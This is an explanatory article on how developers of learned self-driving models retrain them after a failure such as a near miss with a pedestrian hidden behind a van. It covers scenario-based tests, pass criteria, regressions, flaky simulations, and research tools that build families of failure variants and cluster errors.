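# Using verification to confirm that retraining fixed a failure in learned driving models

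## How learned driving models fail and are retrained

A learned driving model consists of one or more neural networks that perceive, predict or plan for a vehicle. It learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules written for each situation. Engineers collect recordings of driving or let the model practise in a simulator, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) until the output is good enough on that material. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo run their cars on such models.

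A car driven by a learned model eventually makes a dangerous mistake. A failure is an observed run, on the road or in simulation, in which the car breaks a stated requirement. Developers usually respond by retraining the model, which means any further training that changes its weights. Retraining includes fine-tuning, which continues from the existing weights with a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties.

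In a hypothetical case, a car is driving down a city street at 40 km/h at dusk when a pedestrian 18 metres ahead steps out from behind a delivery van at the kerb. The car does not yield and passes 60 centimetres in front of her at almost full speed. She jumps back unhurt. With a half-second delay and firm braking (7 m/s²), the car could have stopped in about 14 metres, before reaching her.

### Two ways to build the model

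The older design splits the work among a perception network, which turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects; a prediction network, which estimates where each object will go; and a planner, which picks a path. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, that the typical weakness of this pipeline is that errors in one stage carry over to later stages. If the perception network mistakes the half-visible pedestrian for part of the van, the prediction network does not predict the pedestrian's movement and the planner keeps the car moving, even though both may be working exactly as their developers intended.

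An end-to-end model is a single network that turns sensor input into a planned path or steering commands. Developers train it to imitate recorded driving, or by reinforcement learning. Using a single network removes the hand-made interfaces between modules and avoids the mismatch between separately trained parts, which *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists as a fault of the modular design. But it also makes the model harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues describe these networks as largely "black boxes" that remain fragile in situations that are rare in the training data.

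Vision-language-action models are the recent variant. They put a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, at the core of the driving system. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

a_t = H(F(x | θ))

where x stands for the inputs at time t (camera images, perhaps lidar, an instruction such as "turn left", the car's own speed), F for the vision-language model with weights θ, and H for the part that converts F's internal result into an action a_t, often a list of points the car should reach over the next few seconds. Retraining changes θ, or the weights inside H, or both. Some designs let the language model reason slowly and leave the path itself to a separate, faster planner. Hu and colleagues regard the whole approach as more interpretable because the model can give its reasons in words, though they also list interpretability among the open problems. Caution seems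 right here, since the words are one more output of the network. It can produce "slowing for pedestrian" alongside a path that does not slow.

Waymo's design falls in between. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's account of its own product, describes a fast network that fuses the sensor data and a slower vision-language model. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The parts exchange learned vectors that no human can read, but also plain objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. The plain objects are useful after an incident like the one with the van, because with a pure end-to-end network engineers can examine only the path. In Waymo's design, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the object list. If she was, the problem is in prediction or planning.

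### Why retraining is not a patch

When a neural network fails to stop a car for a pedestrian partly hidden behind a van, the cause is spread over weights that also affect how it handles cyclists, tunnels and rain. Retraining on van scenes changes those shared weights, so it can change the car's behaviour in any situation, including ones the team never thought to connect with vans. In hand-written code, the same failure might come from a single line that drops any object less than half visible. A programmer could find that line, change it, and list the other parts of the program that depend on it.

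Training twice with the same data and method usually produces two different models. Training usually starts from random values in at least some layers and shuffles the order of the examples. The chips also add numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can vary between runs, which can change the rounding. A team can fix the random seeds to make these random choices repeatable, but the result is still only one of many models that the same data and method could produce. Two models trained on identical data may have the same average score but give different outputs for a particular pedestrian behind a van. A test result therefore applies only to the weights that were tested, and keeping the same data or method does not extend it to a retrained model.

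### From one failure to a new release

In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) list the work in one round of repair as incident triage, reproduction, data acquisition, labelling, training, evaluation and release review. They add that people limit the pace of most of this work, even where training runs automatically. Later sections cover published systems that automate parts of this loop.

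Somebody or something has to notice a failure before the model can be retrained to fix it. A collision is obvious, but a near miss with a pedestrian may sit unread in a log. Waymo uses a model it calls the Critic to flag poor driving in those logs, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists feedback from riders and communities as a further source. Waymo also warns that without a robust Critic the driving model risks "grading its own homework". That risk may remain even with a robust Critic, because by Waymo's own description the Critic and the driving model derive from the same underlying model. If that model is poor at spotting people behind vans, both may miss the same pedestrian.

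The team then has to describe what happened in a form that others can test. A scenario is a description of a traffic situation and how it unfolds. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail that have become standard vocabulary:

- A functional scenario uses words: a car approaches a van at the kerb of a two-lane city street, and a pedestrian steps out from behind it.
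- A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and ranges: car speed 20 to 50 km/h, walking speed 0.8 to 2.5 m/s, distance at which she appears 10 to 40 metres.
- A concrete scenario gives every parameter a value: 40 km/h, 1.4 m/s, 18 metres.

Menzel and colleagues wanted several levels because safety experts discuss hazards in natural language, while a simulator needs exact, consistent numbers. The meaning of "concrete" is still not settled. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates concrete scenarios that fix whole trajectories from those that fix only attributes, such as a starting speed. The difference matters for the van because a scenario that prescribes the car's entire path leaves the retrained model nothing to decide.

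Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests have exercised, and the ranges in a logical scenario define such a set. Tests at 20 to 30 km/h cover a third of the speed range above. But the ranges leave out hedges and parked buses, which may hide a pedestrian just as well. A failure family is the set of all scenarios in which the same mechanism produces the failure, and one incident is a single member of it.

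The next step is to get data for retraining. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), written partly at the carmaker Li Auto, describes the common industrial routine, in which product managers receive the failure report and write data requirements, and a data team collects and labels similar scenes. The paper estimates that this often takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars per scenario. Searching existing recordings is cheaper, but it finds only situations the fleet has already encountered. The third option is to generate the data. In the van example, a generative model might produce camera footage of pedestrians emerging at different distances, or engineers might keep the original recording and pair it with a better response, an early and smooth stop. Waymo reports doing the latter with events that its Critic flags.

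The team then retrains the model, normally on a mix of old and new data, as Ma and colleagues do, because a network trained only on van scenes can lose earlier skills. If the team uses reinforcement learning instead, the model drives the van scenario many times in a simulator and receives a penalty whenever it fails to yield.

Engineers then need to check the new weights. In an open-loop test, they play the model a recording and compare its output with what was recorded, but the output doesn't affect what happens next. Even if the retrained model plans to brake at once, the next camera frame still comes from a car that did not brake. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change the simulated or real world that it then reacts to. If the car slows, the gap behind the van comes into view at a different moment, and the pedestrian may hesitate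 or walk on.

Most closed-loop tests run in simulation because it would be too dangerous to have a real person step out from behind a van a thousand times. A simulation can start from a real event. Waymo (2026) showed its driving system evading a vehicle that was going the wrong way, in a run that first follows the actual event and then continues with camera and lidar images produced by a generative model as the run proceeds. A pass in such a test is only as reliable as the images are realistic. If the simulated pedestrian is easier to pick out at dusk than a real one, the test is easier than real driving.

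None of these runs yields a verdict without a pass criterion, the rule that decides whether a run was acceptable (software testers call it an oracle). *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes over a definition from ISO/PAS 21448, an international specification for the safety of automated driving functions: a test case is a scenario plus pass/fail criteria. For the van, the criterion might be that the car never comes within one metre of the pedestrian while moving faster than walking pace. Ma and colleagues use a barer rule. They count a failure if, at some time t within the planning horizon, the distance between the car's planned position and that of any other road user or barrier j falls below a threshold ε:

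‖p_car(t) − p_j(t)‖ < ε

The criterion does not include speed, so if ε is half a metre, the original near miss, at a distance of 60 centimetres and almost 40 km/h, counts as acceptable driving.

The check should include held-out scenarios, which the team has not used for training or for any decision made during training. Without them, the team can't tell whether the car has only memorised this street and this van. The check should also look for regressions, which are behaviours that were right before the update and wrong after it. For example, the car may now yield to the pedestrian but have started braking hard beside every parked van.

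Release is a separate decision. Waymo reports in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces a new vehicle platform. Any approval refers to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to drive. If that domain is city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night but without snow, it includes the van incident but not the same street under fresh snow.

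After release, the developer monitors the fleet to see whether the failure recurs. The fleet may pass many thousands of parked vans before someone steps out in front of a car, so a month without a recurrence is weak evidence that retraining fixed the failure. Meanwhile, the developer finds other failures and repeats the process for them.

How many rounds this takes depends on how much each repair covers, and Chang and colleagues work it out for a simplified case. Let there be M scenarios that the model would fail, each equally likely to turn up next, and let a repair of one scenario succeed with probability p_R. The expected number of rounds until none is left is

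(M / p_R) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M).

If the scenarios fall into K equal groups, each with a shared cause, and the developer repairs a whole group at once with probability p_P, then K replaces M and p_P replaces p_R. With 1,000 scenarios in 100 groups, and success probabilities of one half for a single scenario and one quarter for a group, repairing scenarios individually takes about 15,000 rounds, while repairing them by group takes about 2,100. The paper states that this calculation assumes the model never forgets, so no repair undoes an earlier one. Real retraining doesn't guarantee this, and the paper notes that frequent retraining creates more chances for regressions. Its real-world evidence is weaker than its calculation. It pairs a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck with what it calls a potentially fatal 2025 crash at a school bus, but the article it cites for the 2025 crash is,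 judging by its title, about a Tesla knocking down child-sized dummies.

### Rules, maps and restrictions

A company that announces a fix may not have retrained the model. It might instead write a rule by hand, such as limiting the car to 25 km/h beside any tall parked vehicle, which on the street with the van would cut its stopping distance from about 14 metres to 7. It might change the car's map to mark that street as a slow zone, or restrict where and when the car may drive, for example by keeping it off the street during delivery hours. None of these measures changes the model's weights, so wherever they don't apply, the model will respond to the same pedestrian as it did before.

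All of these remedies appear in the recall reports that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. The closest to a hand-written rule is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which covers automated cars that Avride operates with a person on board to supervise. The cars could veer or merge into an adjacent lane without yielding. Avride's updates constrain sideways manoeuvres and block a lane change when the system identifies a potential conflict. Avride does not call this a rule, and the system may well use a learned network to identify conflicts.

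In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required several conditions at once, including a map with no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface, and a perception system that gave the pole a low "damage score". Waymo added the missing edges to its map and updated the software. Either change might have been enough by itself, so if no car hits a pole afterwards, engineers cannot tell from that record alone whether the software now handles poles properly or the map keeps the cars away from them.

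The quickest remedy is to restrict where and when the cars drive. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report. The restrictions would be expected to reduce the number of cars entering flood water even if the driving model had not changed.

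Companies also restrict driving while they work on a software change. After Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, the company restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo lists better recognition of construction zones among the improvements, which suggests that it retrained a perception network, but it does not say so. It later stopped US freeway driving again while it worked on the remedy for another recall over closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

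These remedies call for different evidence. An engineer can read a rule and test it on both sides of its threshold, compare a map with the street, or confirm a restriction from location logs. Retraining may have changed the car's behaviour anywhere in its operational design domain, so a retrained model needs the whole check, including tests for regressions. Public filings often omit which remedy the company chose. The robotaxi company Zoox describes its remedy only as a software update in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, and Waymo uses the same term for its school-bus remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. An outsider cannot tell from that term whether any weights changed or how much testing the change needed.

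## What it means to say that a failure is fixed

If the developer of the car in the van incident announces that it has retrained the model and that the failure is fixed, "fixed" could mean any of four things. Below, θ stands for the old weights and θ′ for the new ones, and a model "passes" a scenario if it meets the pass criterion every time it drives that scenario.

- The recorded-case claim: with θ′, the car passes the concrete scenario that engineers rebuilt from the incident. One failed run of that scenario refutes it.
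- The family claim: with θ′, the car passes every scenario in the failure family, at any speed or distance and whatever hides the pedestrian. One failing member refutes it, even if thousands of others pass.
- The no-regression claim: for every scenario in the operational design domain, if the car passed with θ, it also passes with θ′. One scenario that went from pass to fail refutes it.
- The road-rate claim: on real roads within that domain, failures of this family occur no more often than a stated limit, say once per 10 million kilometres. A single recurrence doesn't refute it. That takes more recurrences than chance would plausibly produce at the limit, which is a matter of error bounds and comes later.

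The family claim includes the recorded-case claim, because the incident belongs to its own family. Otherwise, the truth of one claim is little evidence for another. A retraining run that changed nothing would satisfy the no-regression claim. The road-rate claim may have been true before retraining, if people rarely step out from behind vans.

Strictly speaking, the claim that a retrained driving model has no regressions is probably always false, because retraining changes weights that affect all of the car's driving. A developer can at most show that the regressions are few and minor.

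### Why one claim does not lead to the next

A model can handle the recorded case correctly by memorising the recording. If a team fine-tunes on the incident for long enough, the network may learn to brake for the lettering on the van that hid the pedestrian. It would then brake every time in the recorded case, but not when the same pedestrian steps out from behind a plain white van.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, measured how much existing driving models depend on familiar details. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The two routes in a pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains a change, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. On average, seven learned models succeeded 22.8% less often on the altered routes than on the familiar ones. The researchers also tested a hand-written planner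 that had direct access to the simulator's data and that they had extended to cover the new scenes. Its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the altered routes were still drivable. Nobody had retrained these models to repair a particular failure, but there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning on a single incident would lead to less memorisation.

In research on automatic bug repair for ordinary software, a patch is called "plausible" if it passes the existing tests, and "correct" only if it also does what the developer's intended fix would do (*ComPass*, 2026). *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one study in which 73% to 81% of automatically generated patches were plausible but incorrect, and another that put the figure at 92% to 98%. Those studies tested tools that edited code and are now old, so the percentages don't carry over to neural networks.

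A model might brake hard for every parked van, and for every bus or hedge big enough to hide a person. If every test scene contains a pedestrian who steps out, this model passes the whole failure family, even though its braking endangers the drivers behind it. The tests therefore also need vans with nobody behind them. Gerstenecker and colleagues include scenes of this sort, with a traffic cone in the next lane or people standing safely on the pavement, where the right response is to keep driving.

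A net count of repairs can hide new failures. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) reports 73 net repairs in a set of difficult scenes after further training of a vision-language-action model. The training repaired 93 scenes and broke 20.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 published ways to fix a trained network, using image classifiers instead of driving models. One method corrected 36.49% of the original network's mistakes but introduced new mistakes on 12.39% of the test images, so overall accuracy barely changed. The original network had misclassified about a third of the images, which means the corrected mistakes also made up about 12% of the test set.

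The simulator can also differ from the street. For example, low sun shining into the real camera might wash out the pedestrian, while the simulator renders dusk without glare. The retrained model could then pass every member of the family in simulation, with no regressions, and still drive at people on a west-facing street in the evening. If the family claim held on real streets without exception, the road-rate claim would follow, but a simulator can test the family claim only on the images it produces. *LaWanle* (2026) leaves out CARLA benchmarks on the grounds that a model can overfit to the simulator's game-engine images and small stock of scripted scenes. Gerstenecker and colleagues do use CARLA, but they don't argue that their results transfer directly to real roads.

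### Meeting the requirement and having the right one

Verification checks whether a product meets its stated requirements, while validation checks whether those were the right requirements. NASA's systems engineering guidance ties verification to each "shall" statement in the specification, and validation to whether the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. According to the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), the functional-safety standard for cars makes much the same distinction, but machine-learning researchers use "validation" differently, usually to mean a simple performance test on a selected dataset. So if a company writes that its retrained model "passed validation", it may mean only that the model scored well on some recordings.

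The pass criterion suggested earlier for the van was that the car never comes within one metre of the pedestrian while moving faster than walking pace. Suppose the retrained model learns to swing out a little and, at 40 km/h, now passes 1.2 metres in front of her instead of 60 centimetres. It meets the criterion in every run, so it passes verification, even though she still has to jump back. The criterion should have required the car to yield, and more tests against the original version would never have revealed the mistake. A bad pass criterion undermines all four claims, because they all depend on it.

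Even when the requirement is right, verification can also go wrong if the team did not properly hold out the test scenarios. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) therefore calls for verification that is sufficiently independent of development, with a log of the measures used to keep the verification data from the development team. Published research has not always met this standard. You et al. point to repair methods whose inventors used part of the test set for the repair.

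### Removing the cause or masking the symptom

Suppose the car's perception network missed the half-hidden pedestrian, and the team retrains only the planner. The new planner slows to 20 km/h beside any tall parked vehicle, which leaves enough time to stop once she is in full view. The van tests now pass, but retraining has not fixed the cause of the failure, because the perception network still misses half-hidden people. When one of them steps out from behind a hedge, nothing will have caused the planner to slow down.

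Slowing down beside vans is sensible driving and may well prevent injuries. But if the developer takes the passed tests as evidence that the car now detects half-hidden pedestrians, it will expect the car to detect them behind hedges too, even if the car has only learned to slow down beside vans.

If the car produces an object list, the list will show whether the perception network still misses the pedestrian. With an end-to-end model, engineers have to change the input and watch what the car does. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) did this by replacing a planner's camera images with stored data from earlier drives past the same spot. The stored data could give the planner the road layout but not the current traffic. On NAVSIMv1, a benchmark that scores four-second plans, the planner scored 91.1 without cameras, against 93.7 for the original with cameras. Without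 cameras, it drove more cautiously, especially where dense traffic was likely, which helped it avoid collisions. In many of the scenes where it stopped at a red light or a crosswalk, the car was already braking when the test began, so the planner only had to continue.

A retrained model could pass the van test in either of these ways. Engineers can check for this by removing the pedestrian from the scene. If the car brakes just as hard without her, the original pass isn't evidence that the model detected her. Löwens and colleagues found much larger drops in score on two closed-loop benchmarks, Bench2Drive and RealEngine, than on NAVSIM, so NAVSIM's short format probably accounts for part of the result.

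The cause may also lie in the planner. In one blocked-road scene in *Fail2Drive*, a model correctly perceived the vehicle in its way but still planned to drive on at full speed, so better perception would not have prevented the collision.

Even when a team finds the faulty network and improves it, the car as a whole can get worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement. Let v be a perception network and w a planner that uses its output. The team replaces v with v′ and then retrains the planner, which becomes w′. The improvement is self-defeating if

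ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v), but ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w)

where ℓ_v and ℓ_w measure each network's error on its own fixed test set. This can happen when the perception network's error measure ignores mistakes that matter to the planner. The new network might detect more pedestrians overall but misjudge the distance to the nearest ones. Wu and colleagues produced self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images, so the possibility isn't confined to theory.

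The difference between cause and symptom also affects how to count later failures. If the retrained car hits someone beside a van, this may be the old failure or a new one with the same outcome. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) generated 180 variants of 30 simulated failures, each meant to preserve the original mechanism. Of these, 94 triggered a failure, but manual reviewers could confirm the original mechanism in only 65. A failure in a variant refutes the claim that the family of failures is fixed only if the same mechanism caused it. Otherwise it is a separate problem, and possibly a regression.

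### Whether retraining made the difference

The usual argument is short: the model failed, the team retrained it, it now passes, so retraining fixed it. It depends on these premises:

1. The old model fails the scenario, and would fail again in today's test.
2. The new model passes it, and would pass again.
3. Apart from the weights, nothing relevant differs between the two tests.
4. The new training data made the difference, and the model would not have passed after just any retraining.

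Even if they are all true, the conclusion covers only the scenarios in the test.

One failed run before retraining and one passed run after it are weak evidence of a fix, because the difference may be due to chance. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, studied flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), they found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky. They also found that the causes included bugs in the simulator and its rendering engine. The share of flaky tests varies a lot between setups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5%, depending on the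 definition of a failed test.

Suppose the old model fails the van scenario in 30% of runs. One of those failures becomes the incident, the team retrains, and the car passes the next run. An unchanged model would have passed it 70% of the time. Twenty passes in a row would be much better evidence of a fix, since an unchanged model would do that less than once in a thousand attempts (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008). Running both models many times therefore controls for chance, but it is slow. The scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each on average, and at that speed, twenty runs of each model would take one machine almost nine hours.

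A retrained model may pass a test it once failed because the test changed. For example, someone may have updated the simulator, shifted a pedestrian's timing or loosened the pass criterion. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites studies in which the same test gave inconsistent results on different simulators. Engineers can check for this by rerunning the old model in the current setup. If the old model now passes too, the retrained model's pass is not evidence that retraining fixed the failure.

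Rerunning the old model also exposes a poor reconstruction. If the old model repeatedly passes a simulation of a failure that happened on the road, the simulation probably lacks whatever caused the failure, such as camera glare. This check requires the team to keep the old weights and the incident data. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar routine for customer-service agents. Its developers freeze each confirmed failure with its traces, and they treat rerunning the original model as a separate check from judging the repair.

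A release may contain changes besides new weights, as when Waymo changed both its map and its software after the utility-pole collision. Engineers can separate the effects by testing the new weights in the old release and the old weights in the new release. If the new weights pass in the old release and the old weights fail in the new one, the new weights fixed the failure. If the old weights pass in the new release, the other changes were enough to fix it without the new weights. If both combinations fail and the complete new release passes, the car needs the new weights and the other changes together.

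None of these controls shows whether adding the van scenes to the training data had any effect. A different random seed or more training might have changed the result in a borderline case. The team can check by retraining with the same method and the same amount of training but without those scenes, preferably several times, since each run produces a different model. In one study, You and colleagues ran each repair method three times. One method, Arachne, corrected an average of 12.7% of the mistakes on a set of handwritten digits, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points.

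If the models trained without the van scenes pass about as often as the model trained with them, the developer still has a model that passes the test but has no reason to expect that collecting similar scenes will repair the next failure.

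## Turning one failure into a family of tests

The van incident gives engineers only one case from the failure family, so they have to construct others to test whether retraining fixed the whole family.

Engineers begin by rebuilding the scene in a simulator, including the street, the van, the dusk light, the pedestrian's path and the car's approach. *The Failure Flywheel* (DiBenigno, 2026) describes how software from the simulation company Parallel Domain turns a car's camera recordings into a simulated scene that engineers can alter. They might swap the pedestrian for a construction worker, or have her step out half a second earlier.

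Next, the engineers look for the critical moments. At 40 km/h the car covers the 18 metres to the pedestrian in 1.6 seconds, and they can learn most of what they need from that interval: when she first appears on the object list, when the planned path changes, and whether the brakes engage. *DriveFuzz* (2022) presents a fuzzer, a tool that keeps altering driving scenarios until something goes wrong. Its developers replayed the recorded runs and examined the critical events, checking, for example, whether the sensors had read the surroundings accurately. They traced the misbehaviour to 34 bugs, but three of these were in the CARLA simulator, so retraining the car would have been the wrong response to them.

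The engineers then write down the suspected mechanism as a claim that tests could disprove. For example, they might write that the perception network does not report a person until most of her body is in view, so the planner brakes too late. If that is right, the old model should keep failing when engineers change the colour of the van, the name of the street or the pedestrian's coat. When they vary her distance, the car's speed or the share of her body that the van hides, the failure should stop somewhere along each scale.

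### Finding where the failure stops

Part of that boundary is physics. A car that travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at a m/s² needs

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

metres to stop. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² of the original example, that is about 9 metres at 30 km/h, 14 at 40 and 21 at 50. If the pedestrian appears 18 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the car cannot stop in time however quickly it detects her. A failure there may show that the car was going too fast for the street, but it is no evidence about perception.

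The rest of the boundary depends on the model. Suppose that at 40 km/h the old model fails when she appears at 18 metres and passes when she appears at 40 metres. Engineers test the midpoint, 29 metres, keep whichever half still contains the change from fail to pass, and repeat. Five tests narrow the 22-metre gap to about 70 centimetres. Each test needs several runs, and the method assumes there is only one change from fail to pass. A neural network may well fail at 18 metres, pass at 22 and fail again at 25, so a few tests at other distances are worth running.

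Repeating the search after retraining is more informative than repeating the incident. If the boundary at 40 km/h has moved from 29 metres to 15, the car now stops almost whenever stopping is possible. If it has moved only to 17.5 metres, the car passes the recorded case with half a metre to spare, and a slightly wetter road might cause the failure again.

### When the outcome repeats but the cause does not

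A failing variant belongs to the family only if the original mechanism caused its failure. Cao and colleagues call this mechanism preservation and distinguish it from symptom recurrence, where a variant merely ends in the same kind of outcome. Their system, Bug2Scenario, starts from failures that DriveFuzz found in Autoware, an open-source driving system.

One of their cases, number 098, shows how easily a variant can lose the mechanism of the original failure. In the original run, the car collided with another road user in its path. Given only the failure label, a language model produced a variant in which the car ran a red light instead. A simple count of failures would have included that run, even though the run is useless for checking whether the collision was fixed. When the language model also had a description of the mechanism, its variant kept the conflict and ended in a collision.

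The researchers call this description a root-cause pattern. It has four parts: the road users and objects involved, the interaction between them, the symptom, and the conditions every variant has to keep. For a collision like the one in case 098, a condition might be that the other road user stays near the car's route. The evidence comes from a short window around the violation and includes the car's speed and braking, nearby objects and the planned route. Anything the recorded evidence does not support goes into a separate uncertainties field and does not restrict the variants.

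A language model drafts the explanation behind the pattern and suggests variants in general terms, such as a different approach route or heavier rain. It does not choose coordinates or judge results. Fixed rules turn each suggestion into a scenario file with positions, speeds and weather values. The rules reject the file if a required field is missing, if a road user would start off the road, or if the route no longer passes through the relevant area. Autoware then drives the scenario in CARLA.

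Two doctoral students in computer science helped review the videos and recorded data. The reviewers labeled each variant "strictly preserved", "partial or boundary" or "not preserved". "Partial or boundary" means they found some of the defining evidence but could not confirm the whole mechanism.

To test whether the pattern helps, Cao and colleagues compared Bug2Scenario with a language model that received only a summary of the scenario and the failure label. Each method produced one variant for every combination of 30 original failures and six language models, or 180 variants in total.

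| Reviewers' label | With the root-cause pattern | Summary and label only | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly preserved | 65 (36.1%) | 53 (29.4%) | 6.7 points | 0.104 |
| Strictly preserved, partial or boundary | 99 (55.0%) | 80 (44.4%) | 10.6 points | 0.011 |

The difference in strictly preserved variants is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.1). The broader measure shows a significant difference, but it includes variants whose mechanism nobody could fully confirm. Both p-values may also be too low, because the 180 pairs come from only 30 original failures, and the six variants of each failure probably tend to succeed or fail together.

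The pattern did not help with collisions. Reviewers confirmed the mechanism in 8 of the 72 variants of failures that involved a collision, compared with 11 without the pattern. Results were better for failures that involved a red light, where reviewers confirmed 43 of 108 variants, compared with 32 without the pattern. These groups are small and overlap, but the collision result is discouraging for a developer whose problem is a near miss with a pedestrian. At that rate, somebody would have to review about 450 attempts to get fifty confirmed variants.

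A variant that no longer fails is also useful, because it marks a point outside the boundary. Bug2Scenario produced few clear examples. Of the 360 variants in the full set, which has two per combination, 178 triggered a failure, and in only 19 did the car reach its goal without one. Another 143 left incomplete records with no failure in them, which is not evidence that the car would have passed. The last 20 either hung or broke down while the simulator was placing the road users.

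Nine of the 30 failures had no strictly preserved variant after the first round. The researchers gave a language model the earlier results and let it try again for up to four more rounds. Of the 132 additional variants, three were confirmed, each for a different failure, and none of those came from the last two rounds. All nine failures combined several symptoms, such as a collision and a lane violation, and some had records that contradicted each other.

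The strict label may also leave out real members of the family, because it applies only to variants whose symptom is compatible with the original's. One bug that DriveFuzz found caused a collision in some scenarios and took the car out of its lane in others, depending on the location and nearby objects. Similarly, late detection of the pedestrian behind the van could make a car brush past her at one speed and swerve into the next lane at another.

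Cao and colleagues suggest rerunning the variants after a software update to see whether the mechanism persists, weakens or disappears. They did not try this with a changed version of Autoware, so it is unknown how well a family of variants would reveal a poor repair.

### Inferring families from many failures

A developer with thousands of failures can work in the other direction and let an algorithm sort them into groups that seem to share a cause. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg developed this idea for networks that process images, together with IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for cars. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, introduced HUDD, which groups images by how the network processed them. For every image that the network got wrong, HUDD works backwards from the output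 and gives each neuron i a relevance score:

R_i = Σ_l (z_il / Σ_m z_ml) × R_l

R_l is the relevance of neuron l in the next layer, z_il is how much neuron i contributed to neuron l, and the sum over m totals the contributions from all the neurons in i's layer. Images with similar scores go into the same cluster, on the assumption that the model failed on them for the same reason.

Fahmy and colleagues tried HUDD on six networks. Four analysed a driver's face or eyes, one detected eyeglasses, and only one, which recognised traffic signs, dealt with the road. HUDD sorted between 506 and 5,371 errors per network into 14 to 71 clusters. An engineer who looked at five images per cluster would see between 1.5% and 23% of the errors. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes how the engineer then works out what the images in a cluster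 have in common and judges how likely and how dangerous that situation is.

HUDD also selects new images that resemble the clusters, and retraining on them raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points. Most of this gain depended little on the clusters. The researchers tested two other methods that labelled the same number of images but did not use clusters to choose them, and the better one came within 0.30 to 2.08 points of HUDD. The researchers also measured the gain on the test images whose errors had formed the clusters, so those images were not properly held out.

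In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) replaced the neuron scores with visual features from a general-purpose image network, so their system, SAFE, needs no access to the failed network's internals. Retraining gained 0.79 to 34.18 points. For three of the networks, the researchers had listed conditions likely to cause errors, such as a head turned fully to one side. SAFE's clusters typically covered 64% to 92% of these conditions, depending on the network. An engineer who relied on the clusters would not have known to build test families for the rest.

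The researchers also asked 19 doctoral students to pick out what the images in a cluster had in common. The share who got it right was 89% with five images and 74% with fifteen. The difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that more images help.

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, which uses a simulator to generate images that resemble those in a cluster and make the network fail, along with similar images that do not. An algorithm compares the two sets and derives a rule that separates them, for example that the network fails if the head turns by more than 60 degrees and the illumination angle exceeds 45 degrees.

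The researchers checked the rules for each cluster with 500 new images. One head-pose network's accuracy was 87.0% on random images but only 6.2% to 79.8%, depending on the cluster, on images inside the limits SEDE had found. Across three networks, accuracy was significantly lower inside the limits for 25 of 26 clusters. In 20 of the clusters, several simulator settings varied much less than they did in random images, which suggests that those failures needed a combination of conditions. Engineers who change one setting at a time can miss such a combination.

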